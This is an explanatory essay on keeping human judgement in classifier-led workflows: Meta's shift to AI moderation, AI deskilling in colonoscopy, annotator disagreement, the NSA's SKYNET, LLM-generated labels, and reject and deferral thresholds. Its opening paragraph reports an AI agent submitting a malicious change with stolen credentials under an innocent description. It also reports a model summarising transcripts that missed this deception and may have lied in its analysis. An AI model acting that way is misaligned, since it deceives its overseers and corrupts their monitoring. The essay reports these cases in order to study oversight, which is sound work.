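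Delegating the reading caused other errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. METR also says that without AI, people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

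### Meta's move to AI moderation

METR's researchers could correct a misreading before they published, whereas a moderation system acts on its classifications immediately. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years used AI to detect spam and abuse while paying outside firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand. In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced systems, which use large language models, would take over more of the work during the next few years, and that it would rely less on the outside firms.

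Meta said AI would take on work "better-suited to technology". Its examples were repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still design, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta promised to deploy only systems that had consistently outperformed its existing methods.

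Meta's early tests give some reason to hand scam detection to AI, even if classifiers are bad at cases nobody has defined. The company says its AI found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Language models are trained on text about many frauds, so they may recognise a new variation without being given an example. But these scams used new methods within a category Meta had already defined, and detecting them is easier than finding a kind of harm for which the company has no category.

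Meta quickly shifted moderation work from human reviewers to language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says the models had already replaced about half of all human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It had been using Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

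Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's moderation systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. Users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed, and one employee said that even knowing someone at Meta was little help with a highly nuanced case. An insider quoted in the *Financial Times* report had similarly complained that harmless posts were being removed or hidden, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

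Meta rejected the description. It said that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. It also said users could appeal.

Both accounts could be true. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 posts are hard because they involve satire, local slang or a language with few speakers.

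| | 90,000 ordinary posts | 10,000 hard posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by people | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes by AI | 5,700 | 3,000 | 8,700 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the hard posts, so an employee who handles difficult cases would see more mistakes even as the company's average improved.

Results seem to vary by category, judging by Meta's own numbers. In its March announcement, Meta claimed that its systems found twice as many adult sexual solicitation violations as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later average covers comparable tests, some other categories must have improved by less than 13% or got worse. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes a narrower claim the company made in 2025, that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas".

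An average also counts different kinds of mistake equally unless someone weights them, so wrongly removing a news report about a massacre counts the same as leaving up an advertisement for fake trainers. The testers count a decision as a mistake if it differs from the answer they treated as correct, but on a nuanced post the correct answer is itself in dispute. The test also doesn't measure what happens after the decision. If a system makes fewer wrong removals but the smaller teams correct fewer of them, more posts could stay down by mistake.

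The employees' evidence has the opposite weakness. They can describe failures in detail, but a journalist who collects complaints can't tell how common the failures are. To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish error rates for each language and type of post, separating wrong removals from missed violations, and report how many wrong removals it reverses on appeal.

### What happens to the analysts' own skill

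Meta plans to keep people for the most difficult decisions, but those people may have learned their judgement on easier ones. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced intelligence analysts about how they make decisions, and argue that designers of AI systems should understand how analysts gain expertise so that the systems don't interfere. Interviews can't show whether analysts are losing skill. Better measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

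*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres before and after it came into routine use. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

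The researchers told The Hospitalist that each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they called the fall in unaided detection "a genuine change in behavior". Their paper was more cautious, concluding that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. The caution is sensible because the study did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after exposure. Different patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

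A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, with each doctor working without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

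| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

The Norwegian trial addressed a different question from the Polish study, so it isn't a replication. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a team that uses a classifier every day and occasionally has to work without it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which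 unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, but the experience doctors gained over the study's three years could have hidden a loss.

The Norwegian figures are also consistent with a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in their skill.

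## Human judgement stored in labels and instructions

In a classifier-led workflow, most decisions depend on judgements that people made earlier, about other items.

### One message, from guideline to decision

Suppose the guideline in the recall investigation reads, "Mark a message relevant if it discusses the faulty part." Three engineers and two lawyers label the message "Can we drop Harlow before the audit?" The engineers mark it relevant because they know the faulty part is the only one Harlow supplies. The lawyers mark it not relevant because it doesn't mention a part. One engineer hesitates because the company was also arguing with Harlow about prices.

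The guideline's writer did not anticipate messages that name only a supplier. The form accepts only yes or no, so the file doesn't record the annotators' reasons or the engineer's hesitation. The team then takes a majority vote, which removes the lawyers' view as well. During training, the software adjusts its settings slightly so that messages like this one score higher. After thousands of adjustments, nobody can easily trace a later score back to the engineers' votes.

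A month later the classifier flags a message that nobody has read: "Harlow wants to sponsor the summer party." The label kept the engineers' answer but not their reason, which would have helped someone write a better rule. A panel of three lawyers and two engineers would have labelled the original message not relevant, and the classifier would have scored messages about Harlow lower.

Chance also affects which label a panel chooses. If 60% of all suitable annotators would call the message relevant, a random panel of five would still vote against it about 32% of the time.

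### What to do with a three-to-two split

During training, the software compares its score for each message, *p*, with a target, *t*, and adjusts itself to reduce a penalty. A common penalty is

penalty = −[*t* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *t*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest when *p* equals *t*. The choice of target therefore determines whether the classifier learns anything about the disagreement.

| Method | Target for the Harlow message | What an overseer can see later |
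|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | A high score, as if all five had agreed |
| Vote share | 0.6 | A middling score on similar messages, which suggests doubt |
| Separate annotators | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Which annotators would probably disagree |

*Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) calls the share of annotators who choose a label a "soft label", and cites research in which training on soft labels as well as majority votes significantly improved a model. But a soft label of 0.6 can mean that everyone finds a message unclear, or that engineers are sure of one answer and lawyers are sure of the other. More reading might settle the first case, but in the second, someone has to decide whose view the organisation wants.

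Modelling annotators separately can distinguish the two cases. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one model with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each annotator. On seven yes-or-no tasks, it performed as well as or better than a model trained on combined labels, and its uncertainty estimates tracked real disagreement more closely than traditional estimates did. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which reduces the computing needed. It reports better classification than either majority voting or modelling every annotator separately.

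These methods need several annotators per message. At the pace assumed earlier, labelling 3,000 messages takes 50 hours if each is labelled once and 250 if each is labelled five times. The extra information can also be lost in the system's output. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* points out that systems trained on soft labels have often still reduced their output to a single label. A reviewer who sees only "relevant" learns no more than she would have from a majority vote.

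### Choosing which examples people label

With labels this expensive, a team may let the software choose where to spend them. This is active learning: the software scores the unlabelled messages, asks people to label those it expects to learn most from, retrains and repeats. One way to choose is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

A message with a score of 0.5 has the maximum entropy of 1 and goes to the front of the queue, while one with a score of 0.02 has an entropy of about 0.14 and a person will probably never see it.

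This is sensible when the classifier's confident scores are correct. But a message about "the clip" might score 0.02 because that nickname was missing from the training examples. An annotator could correct the error in a minute, but the software won't select the message for labelling. In active learning, people still supply every label, but they no longer choose which messages to label.

Labelling at random has the opposite problem. In the invented stream, 3,000 randomly chosen messages would include about three relevant ones, too few to learn much from. Teams looking for something rare therefore usually start with examples they already have, even if there are only a few.

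### SKYNET and the seven known couriers

NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012, describes a classifier that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built from very few examples to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The known positives were seven pairs of identifiers, each a phone number and a SIM card's identity number. The NSA wanted to find others that behaved similarly among about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan. Selectors don't match people one to one, since one person can have several phones and several people can share one.

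The software measured 80 features of how each phone travelled and communicated. To test it, the NSA left out one known courier at a time, trained the software on the others and checked whether it could find the missing one. The NSA assumed that randomly drawn selectors were innocent. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the innocent selectors. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this rate would produce about 99,000 false hits among 55 million selectors.

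The NSA then added more positive examples by searching its reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 selectors. If the data contained 100 couriers, for example, the classifier would find 50 of them, and about 1% of the flagged selectors would belong to couriers.

The added labels were weaker than the original seven. A keyword search doesn't distinguish between a report that identifies someone as a courier, one that rules him out and one that mentions his cousin. Selecting numbers by their travel patterns also favours examples that resemble what the classifier was already built to detect.

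Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that the algorithm was good but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The test was too small to give a precise detection rate, since finding four of seven couriers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The agency also already knew about these seven, and they may differ from couriers who had avoided detection.

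The NSA had one encouraging result from the full data. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random 500. The classifier therefore agreed with the agency's existing suspicions far more often than chance would predict, but those suspicions could be wrong.

The top-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda and also name his employer. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he denied any association with al-Qaeda. He said his work required him to talk to people connected to terrorists and to travel where terrorists were active. A courier may make similar calls and trips for a different reason, but phone records do not contain the reason.

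Nobody outside the government knows what the NSA did with these scores. Popular Science notes that the agency may have refined the method or abandoned it. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says that SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets for drone strikes by itself, and that such analysis was more likely one source among several. Zaidan argued that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the United States might kill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the court found this too speculative, because appearing in an intelligence database doesn't prove that someone is on that list.

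### Human labels against a language model's

A team with too few labelled examples can now ask a language model to label thousands. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested whether such labels could replace human ones. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. The language model Llama 3.3 picked out 25,974 that concerned immigration, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled each as anti-immigrant or not.

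Six crowdworkers also labelled 5,000 of the comments. Three or six people judged each of 1,200 comments, and their majority vote became the answer key. The other 3,800 comments, each labelled by one person, were for training. The researchers then trained four small models on different sets of labels and tested them against the answer key. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision and recall:

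F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the average F1 for the two categories, with the range across the four models.

| Training labels | Cost | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, chosen by active learning | $44 | 0.703–0.714 |
| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | $6 | 0.703–0.710 |
| 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels | $43 | 0.730–0.735 |

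Human labels were better than an equal number from GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 made up the difference with nearly seven times as many, at about a seventh of the cost. The saving may be smaller, because Hakimi and colleagues spread the $416 cost of the human study evenly over 5,000 comments, though the 1,200 test comments needed several judgements each. Spreading the cost evenly over judgements instead would put the cost of the 3,800 training labels nearer $194.

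Active learning by entropy did little better than random selection. With human labels, its final scores were between 0.002 and 0.026 higher. The researchers attribute this to Llama's filtering, which had already concentrated the useful comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the filtered comments as anti-immigrant, so even a random batch contained many examples. The result probably wouldn't hold for the invented stream, where one message in a thousand is relevant.

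The similar F1 scores hide a difference in the errors. On a test set of about 1,020 comments, one of the four models made these mistakes on average:

| | Trained on 3,800 human labels | Trained on 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 124 | 243 |
| Missed | 87 | 21 |

If a platform removed every comment the classifier flagged, switching to GPT-5.2's labels would nearly double the wrongful removals and cut the misses by three-quarters. Which set of labels is better depends on what the platform does with flagged comments. The model trained on GPT-5.2's labels was also more confident when it flagged a comment wrongly, so sending only uncertain items to human reviewers would catch fewer of these errors.

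GPT-5.2 and the annotators disagreed most over comments about policy. On border control, they agreed on only 45% of comments. All 18 disputed comments on that topic targeted a politician or a policy, as in "Who opened the borders?"

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 confused criticism of policy with hostility to a group, but they gave the model and the human annotators different instructions. The annotators judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, in a second question, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 got a single definition of "anti-immigrant" that included opposition to "immigration policies" and calls for stricter borders. When it flagged a complaint about open borders, it may have been following its instructions.

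The wording probably doesn't explain everything. An independent expert relabelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the earlier answers. The researchers compared her labels with those of Qwen, another language model, which had received the annotators' two questions and guidelines. The two disagreed on 29 comments, and Qwen labelled 26 of those "anti-immigrant". The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the comments and with Qwen on 76%.

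Human annotators applied labels at very different rates. In the main round, the strictest annotator labelled 37% of comments as anti-immigrant and the most lenient 16%. On welfare and economic competition, the rates across the whole study ranged from 18% to 65%. Only one person labelled each training comment, so its label depended partly on who received it, and the training set could not record disagreement over individual comments. The study paid for about 26 hours of annotation, or around 11 seconds per judgement.

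### Instructions in place of labels

GPT-5.2 could also do the sorting itself, without a smaller classifier or training labels. At the price in the study, labelling a million short comments would cost about $1,700. The human judgement in such a system is mainly in the instructions, along with whatever the model learned in training.

Instructions have an advantage over labels because people can read them. An overseer who finds "calls for stricter borders" in the definition can object immediately, but would have trouble finding the same rule in 25,974 labels.

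But a written rule never covers everything, and labelling by hand helps to find the gaps. An annotator who reaches the Harlow message may ask whether suppliers count, which alerts the rule's author to the omission. A language model will usually answer without asking, then treat thousands of similar messages in a similar way, so nobody learns that the rule was unclear.

Instructions can also hide uncertainty about how a comment should be labelled. The study's prompt required GPT-5.2 to label ambiguous or sarcastic comments "not anti-immigrant". That is a reasonable default for a platform that wants to avoid wrongful removals, but it gives unclear comments the same label as clearly harmless ones. Allowing "unclear" as a third answer would separate them, at least when the model detects its own uncertainty.

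### When labels go out of date

Even good labels describe the material as it was when people labelled it. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues describe this problem in Google's video moderation in *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*. Policies change, new ones are added (such as for Covid anti-vaccination content), and the videos people upload change too, so the team continuously needs new labels.

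The two kinds of change require different fixes. If staff start using a new name for the part, the old labels are still correct and the team needs examples that use the name. If the lawyers decide that messages about suppliers now count, some of the old labels are wrong. Adding new examples without correcting those labels would train the classifier on both the old rule and the new one.

Drift can be hard to notice from the number of flagged messages. Suppose "the clip" catches on until 30% of relevant messages use only that name, and the classifier finds one in five of those. Out of 1,000 relevant messages, it now finds 725 instead of 950, so its recall falls from 95% to 72.5%. The flagged pile shrinks by only about 1%, from 20,930 messages to 20,705, and reviewers would probably see nothing unusual.

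People may also be producing fewer labels just when teams need them. When an organisation replaces reviewers with a model, as Meta is doing, it loses decisions it could have used to train the model's next version. The remaining reviewers mostly see flagged items, so they can correct false positives but rarely supply examples of what the classifier missed.

Reviewers each produce more labels when they see the model's predictions. At Google, hints marked video segments that the model predicted might break a policy. A later version of the hints led reviewers to mark 24% more segments per video than the first. Over three months of use, the additional labels helped improve the models in some policy areas. But the hints covered only 18 policies, and a platform typically has hundreds. Labels may therefore accumulate where the model already performs well enough to give hints. Deodhar and colleagues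 acknowledge that reviewers may rely too much on the hints and develop blind spots.

Labels made by a model can make up for a shortage of human labels, but they can't be used to detect that model's bias. If Hakimi and colleagues had used GPT-5.2's labels as the answer key, many of the 243 false positives would have counted as correct. They found these errors because people had labelled 1,200 test comments, at a cost of around $220, estimated from the study's average cost per judgement. An organisation that can afford only a few human labels will often benefit more from using them for testing than for training.

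### Keeping the labels useful

When annotators disagree, researchers can revise the guideline. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten people a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers divided the question in two and recruited new annotators, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. The new questions may not account for the whole improvement, because the annotators and the exact statistics also changed. Using two questions also made it easier to see what annotators disagreed about. For example, all six agreed that "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively.

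More agreement among annotators isn't always an improvement, because a guideline can increase agreement by ruling out a reasonable view. Under the two-question version, "Islam does not belong in Germany" can count as not anti-immigrant because it doesn't mention immigrants. Hakimi and colleagues accept that GPT-5.2's broader reading may be defensible. Agreement among annotators can't settle what the category is for, so someone in the organisation has to decide.

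Experts can decide disputed cases. In the 120-comment check, the expert agreed with the crowd on 96% of the comments where it had been unanimous and with the majority on 72% of those where it had split. If she had read only the 39 split comments, she would have found 11 of her 14 disagreements with the majority, with about a third of the work. She also wrote notes on 45 comments, such as "restrictive position, but no clear derogation", recording reasons that the label alone would have lost. The team should keep the original votes too, because the expert's answer alone doesn't show that the crowd disagreed.

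To keep up with drift, a team needs fresh labels on messages that the classifier did not select. A random sample of the whole stream can supply them, but it may miss rare wording. If 50 of the million messages use only "the clip", a sample of 3,000 will probably contain none of them. The investigator who asks former employees what they called the part is much more likely to find those messages, which can then become training examples. Filters applied before labelling can also leave out relevant messages. In the TikTok study, annotators labelled only comments that Llama had selected, so any hostile comment it missed was absent from both the training labels and the test.

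Each label also needs a record of where it came from:

- who or what made it, and under which version of the guideline or prompt
- how the item was chosen, for example at random, by active learning or because the classifier had flagged it
- whether the annotator saw a model's suggestion first
- the individual votes, and any reason or doubt the annotator gave

Such a record lets a team that changes its rule on suppliers find and redo the labels made under the old rule. The team can also exclude labels that followed a model's suggestion when it tests that model.

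A record should also show whether a reviewer looked and found nothing or didn't look. When a Google reviewer marked no violation in part of a video, that part went into the training data as harmless, although the reviewer might never have watched it. A later version of the tool let reviewers explicitly reject a hint, which gave the team negative labels that a person had made.

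## Choosing which items a person sees

Labelling and training give an organisation a score for every message. Someone still has to choose which messages to act on, which to send to a reviewer and which to pass unread. An organisation that can put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is can calculate the score thresholds that separate these groups.

### From a score to a decision

The calculation needs calibrated scores, which match how often items turn out to be relevant. For example, about 95% of the messages that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.95 are relevant.

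Let *p* be a message's score, *M* the cost of missing a relevant message and *F* the cost of a false alarm, meaning action on an irrelevant one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the message then costs *p* × *M* on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a miss is as bad as losing 200 minutes of a reviewer's time, and a false alarm is as bad as losing 10. The organisation should then flag every message with more than a 4.8% chance of being relevant. Most messages near that threshold are irrelevant, but those above it are still worth flagging because a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

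Now suppose a reviewer can read the message first, at a cost of *r*, and always judges it correctly. Review is the cheapest choice when *r* is less than both of the other costs, which gives two thresholds:

*r* ÷ *M* < *p* < 1 − *r* ÷ *F*

If a review takes one minute, people should read the messages that score between 0.5% and 90%. The system automatically passes messages that score lower and acts on those that score higher.

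| Chance that the message is relevant | Cost of passing it | Cost of acting unread | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 9.97 | 1 | Pass |
| 2% | 4 | 9.8 | 1 | Review |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 1 | Review |
| 95% | 190 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |

With these costs, the invented stream of a million messages looks like this:

| Policy | Reading | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
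|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Act on all 20,930 flagged messages unread | 0 | 199,800 | 10,000 | 209,800 |
| Review all 20,930 flagged messages | 20,930 | 0 | 10,000 | 30,930 |
| Read all million messages | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Acting on every flag without reading it costs slightly more than having no classifier. Having a reviewer read the same flags before anyone acts on them cuts the cost by about 85%.

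### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a machine reject an item instead of classifying it comes from work on character recognition. Chow (1957) looked for the best rule for a machine that reads characters, and assigned weights to its errors, rejections and correct readings.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's later rule, from 1970, for two categories. Either kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *c*, so the machine rejects any item with a probability between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it leaves items between 20% and 80% undecided. This is the two-threshold rule above with *M* and *F* both set to 1, and the band is symmetrical only because they are equal.

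*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. The 2020 paper partly answers this objection, since the rule depends only on which side of each threshold an item falls. If the threshold is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Errors near a threshold still matter, and when relevant items are rare, many items can lie near the lower threshold.

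### When the assumptions fail

Even a modest rate of reviewer error lowers the upper threshold sharply. If reviewers miss a share *m* of the relevant messages they read, and make no other errors, review costs *r* + *p* × *m* × *M*. With *m* at 10%, the lower threshold barely changes, from 0.5% to 0.56%, but the upper one falls from 90% to 30%. Above 30%, the cost of reading plus the reviewers' occasional misses, at 200 each, exceeds the cost of the false alarms they would prevent.

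That result depends on a false alarm costing only 10, so it is not a general argument against human approval. If the action were passing someone's name to the police, the organisation might set the cost at 1,000. With the same imperfect reviewer, the upper threshold would then be about 98%.

People will dispute these costs, and the formula shows which threshold each dispute affects. With perfect reviewers, the lower threshold depends only on *r* and *M*. If a miss costs 2,000, people should read everything above 0.05%; if it costs 20, they can start at 5%. The cost of a false alarm, *F*, affects only the upper threshold, so if users persuaded a platform to raise *F*, the same posts would still pass unread. The platform has a reason to set *F* too low, because it pays for the reviews while users bear most of the harm from wrongful removals.

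An organisation that can't agree on how to weigh errors against review time can limit the amount of review instead. The method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* limits the share of each category that the classifier may decline to decide. Such a limit still implies a trade-off between errors and review time. If reviewers have time only for messages scored between 2.5% and 50%, the effect in this example is the same as counting each review as 5 minutes.

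Poor calibration can do more damage than a disagreement over how serious each kind of error is. Because relevant messages are rare, a team might train its classifier on a batch in which half the messages are relevant. In that batch, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is relevant. In the stream, irrelevant messages outnumber relevant ones by 999 to 1, so the same message has odds of about 9 to 999, or a 0.9% chance of being relevant. A team that used the raw score would act on the message without anyone reading it, when the message only barely warrants a review.

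To check calibration, people label a sample of messages at each score level and compare the results with the scores. This works well for high scores but takes far more labels at the lower threshold. If 5 messages in a sample of 1,000 are relevant, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the team can't tell from the sample whether those messages are worth reading.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. This can compensate for scores that are too high in one category and too low in another, but not for scores that are wrong only for some messages within a category, such as those from one department.

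Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. One that gave every message in the stream a score of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated and would never find anything.

### Accuracy against review load

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, looked for the pair of thresholds that gives the highest F1 score for a fixed amount of review. They simulated 10,000 items at a time, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each simulation 100 times. They then plotted the highest F1 score for each amount of review.

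In the main simulation, half of the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1. With people reviewing 20% of the items, the best achievable F1 was about 0.93. Additional review raised F1 by progressively smaller amounts. Precision rose sharply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall improved more slowly. In the million-message stream, a 20% budget would mean about 3,300 hours of reading.

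Muric and Minton also tested their procedure on scores from a real system, which their company uses to decide whether two records describe the same thing. Nobody had labelled the pairs of records, so F1 was calculated by treating the classifier's scores as correct and assuming that reviewers made no mistakes. The results looked much better than the earlier ones, with F1 above 0.985 when people reviewed fewer than 3% of the pairs, but an overconfident classifier would also have produced a high F1. Muric and Minton accept that this test shows only that their procedure runs on real scores.

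Their analysis also shows that the best items to review depend on the goal. If the goal is accuracy alone, a review is worth most at a score of 50%, where the classifier's decision is a coin toss. With the costs used here, it is worth most at 4.8%, the single threshold from the first formula. Reviewing a message at that score reduces expected cost by the equivalent of about 8.5 minutes, after subtracting the cost of the review, compared with 4 minutes at 50%. A team that sends reviewers the items with scores closest to 50% is therefore assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that both kinds of error are equally costly.

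### Learning to defer

A threshold on the classifier's confidence doesn't account for whether a person would do better on a particular item. Suppose the classifier is right about 80% of German messages and 80% of messages about test reports. The reviewers read German badly, so they get only 70% of the German messages right, but they get 98% of the messages about test reports right. The threshold could easily send them both kinds. Learning to defer trains the system to predict when a person will do better, so it would send them only the messages about test reports.

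Muric and Minton trace this approach through several papers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier and its deferral rule together in 2020. Verma and Nalisnick extended the idea to several experts, so that a system could, for example, send a contract to a lawyer and a test report to an engineer. Mozannar and colleagues later proved that finding the best combination of classifier and deferral rule is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear classifiers.

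Learning to defer needs records of what people decided on many items, along with correct answers from another source. If the team treats the reviewers' own answers as correct, the reviewers will appear never to make mistakes, and the system can't learn where they do. The records also go out of date when the reviewers' abilities change, such as when the team hires a German speaker.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that average harm is a poor guide to which posts people should review. One type of post might always be slightly objectionable, so a reviewer would learn little from any single example. Another might be harmless on average but occasionally contain a serious threat. A rule that uses only the average would send people the first type because it is closer to the borderline, but reviewing the second does more good.

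### Confident errors

All these rules depend on the system signalling that it might be wrong. If the 50 messages that call the faulty part "the clip" score 2%, a reviewer will read them, because the cost-based band starts at 0.5%. At 0.1% they would go unread, however wrong that score is. An irrelevant message that scores 97% would also escape review and lead directly to action.

The reviewers' results won't reveal the problem, because the review pile looks the same even as more of these messages arrive. Retraining the classifier on the reviewers' decisions mainly improves it on messages that were already hard for it to classify.

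Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a machine to decline a decision: ambiguity, where similar items have different correct answers, and novelty, where the item is unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) places novel items in regions where the classifier had little or no training data. A common rule rejects an item when its most likely category has a low probability. This rule catches ambiguous items but can miss novel ones. Even a separate tool for finding unusual messages might miss one about "the clip", which may look ordinary apart from one word.

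Lykouris and Weng address the related problem that posts nobody reviews never produce labels. Their system also sends reviewers some posts to get labels, choosing types for which it has too little evidence to decide whether to keep or remove them. It gives these posts priority but allows only one in the queue at a time, to avoid using up the reviewers' hours. This finds a new kind of post if the system treats it as a separate type. If the system groups messages about "the clip" with thousands of harmless messages about office supplies, it will appear to have plenty of evidence already. Finding the messages about "the clip" then depends on sampling what the classifier passed.

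### Routing by disagreement

Another way to find errors a classifier makes with high confidence is to run a second classifier and send people the items on which the two disagree. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) used three language models to judge 20,000 items on compliance with international accounting standards. The models disagreed on 8,839 items, and the project prioritized those for human annotators, who didn't see the models' answers. The project kept the 11,161 unanimous items for training without human review, so if all three models made the same mistake, it would become a training label.

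In the invented stream, the first classifier misses 50 relevant messages. If a second classifier also misses 50 and its errors are independent, only 2 or 3 of their misses overlap. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.75, close to what researchers measured between large companies' models in forecasting, about 38 overlap. Sending a person the messages on which the classifiers disagree would then recover only about 12 of the 50 that the first classifier missed.

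Disagreement between models better identifies items that people find difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that different models disagreed much more on texts that had divided human annotators. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to improve this signal by comparing the models' reasons as well as their votes. They gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression, and asked each to keep or remove a post and explain why. They were especially interested in posts where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions, because more information might not settle those cases.

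They tested this on 1,000 posts from a collection that keeps each annotator's rating, and tried to predict the quarter of posts that annotators disagreed on most. Their measure was how often a method ranks a random post from that quarter above a random post from the rest. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Signal used for routing | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Split in the five votes | 0.66 |
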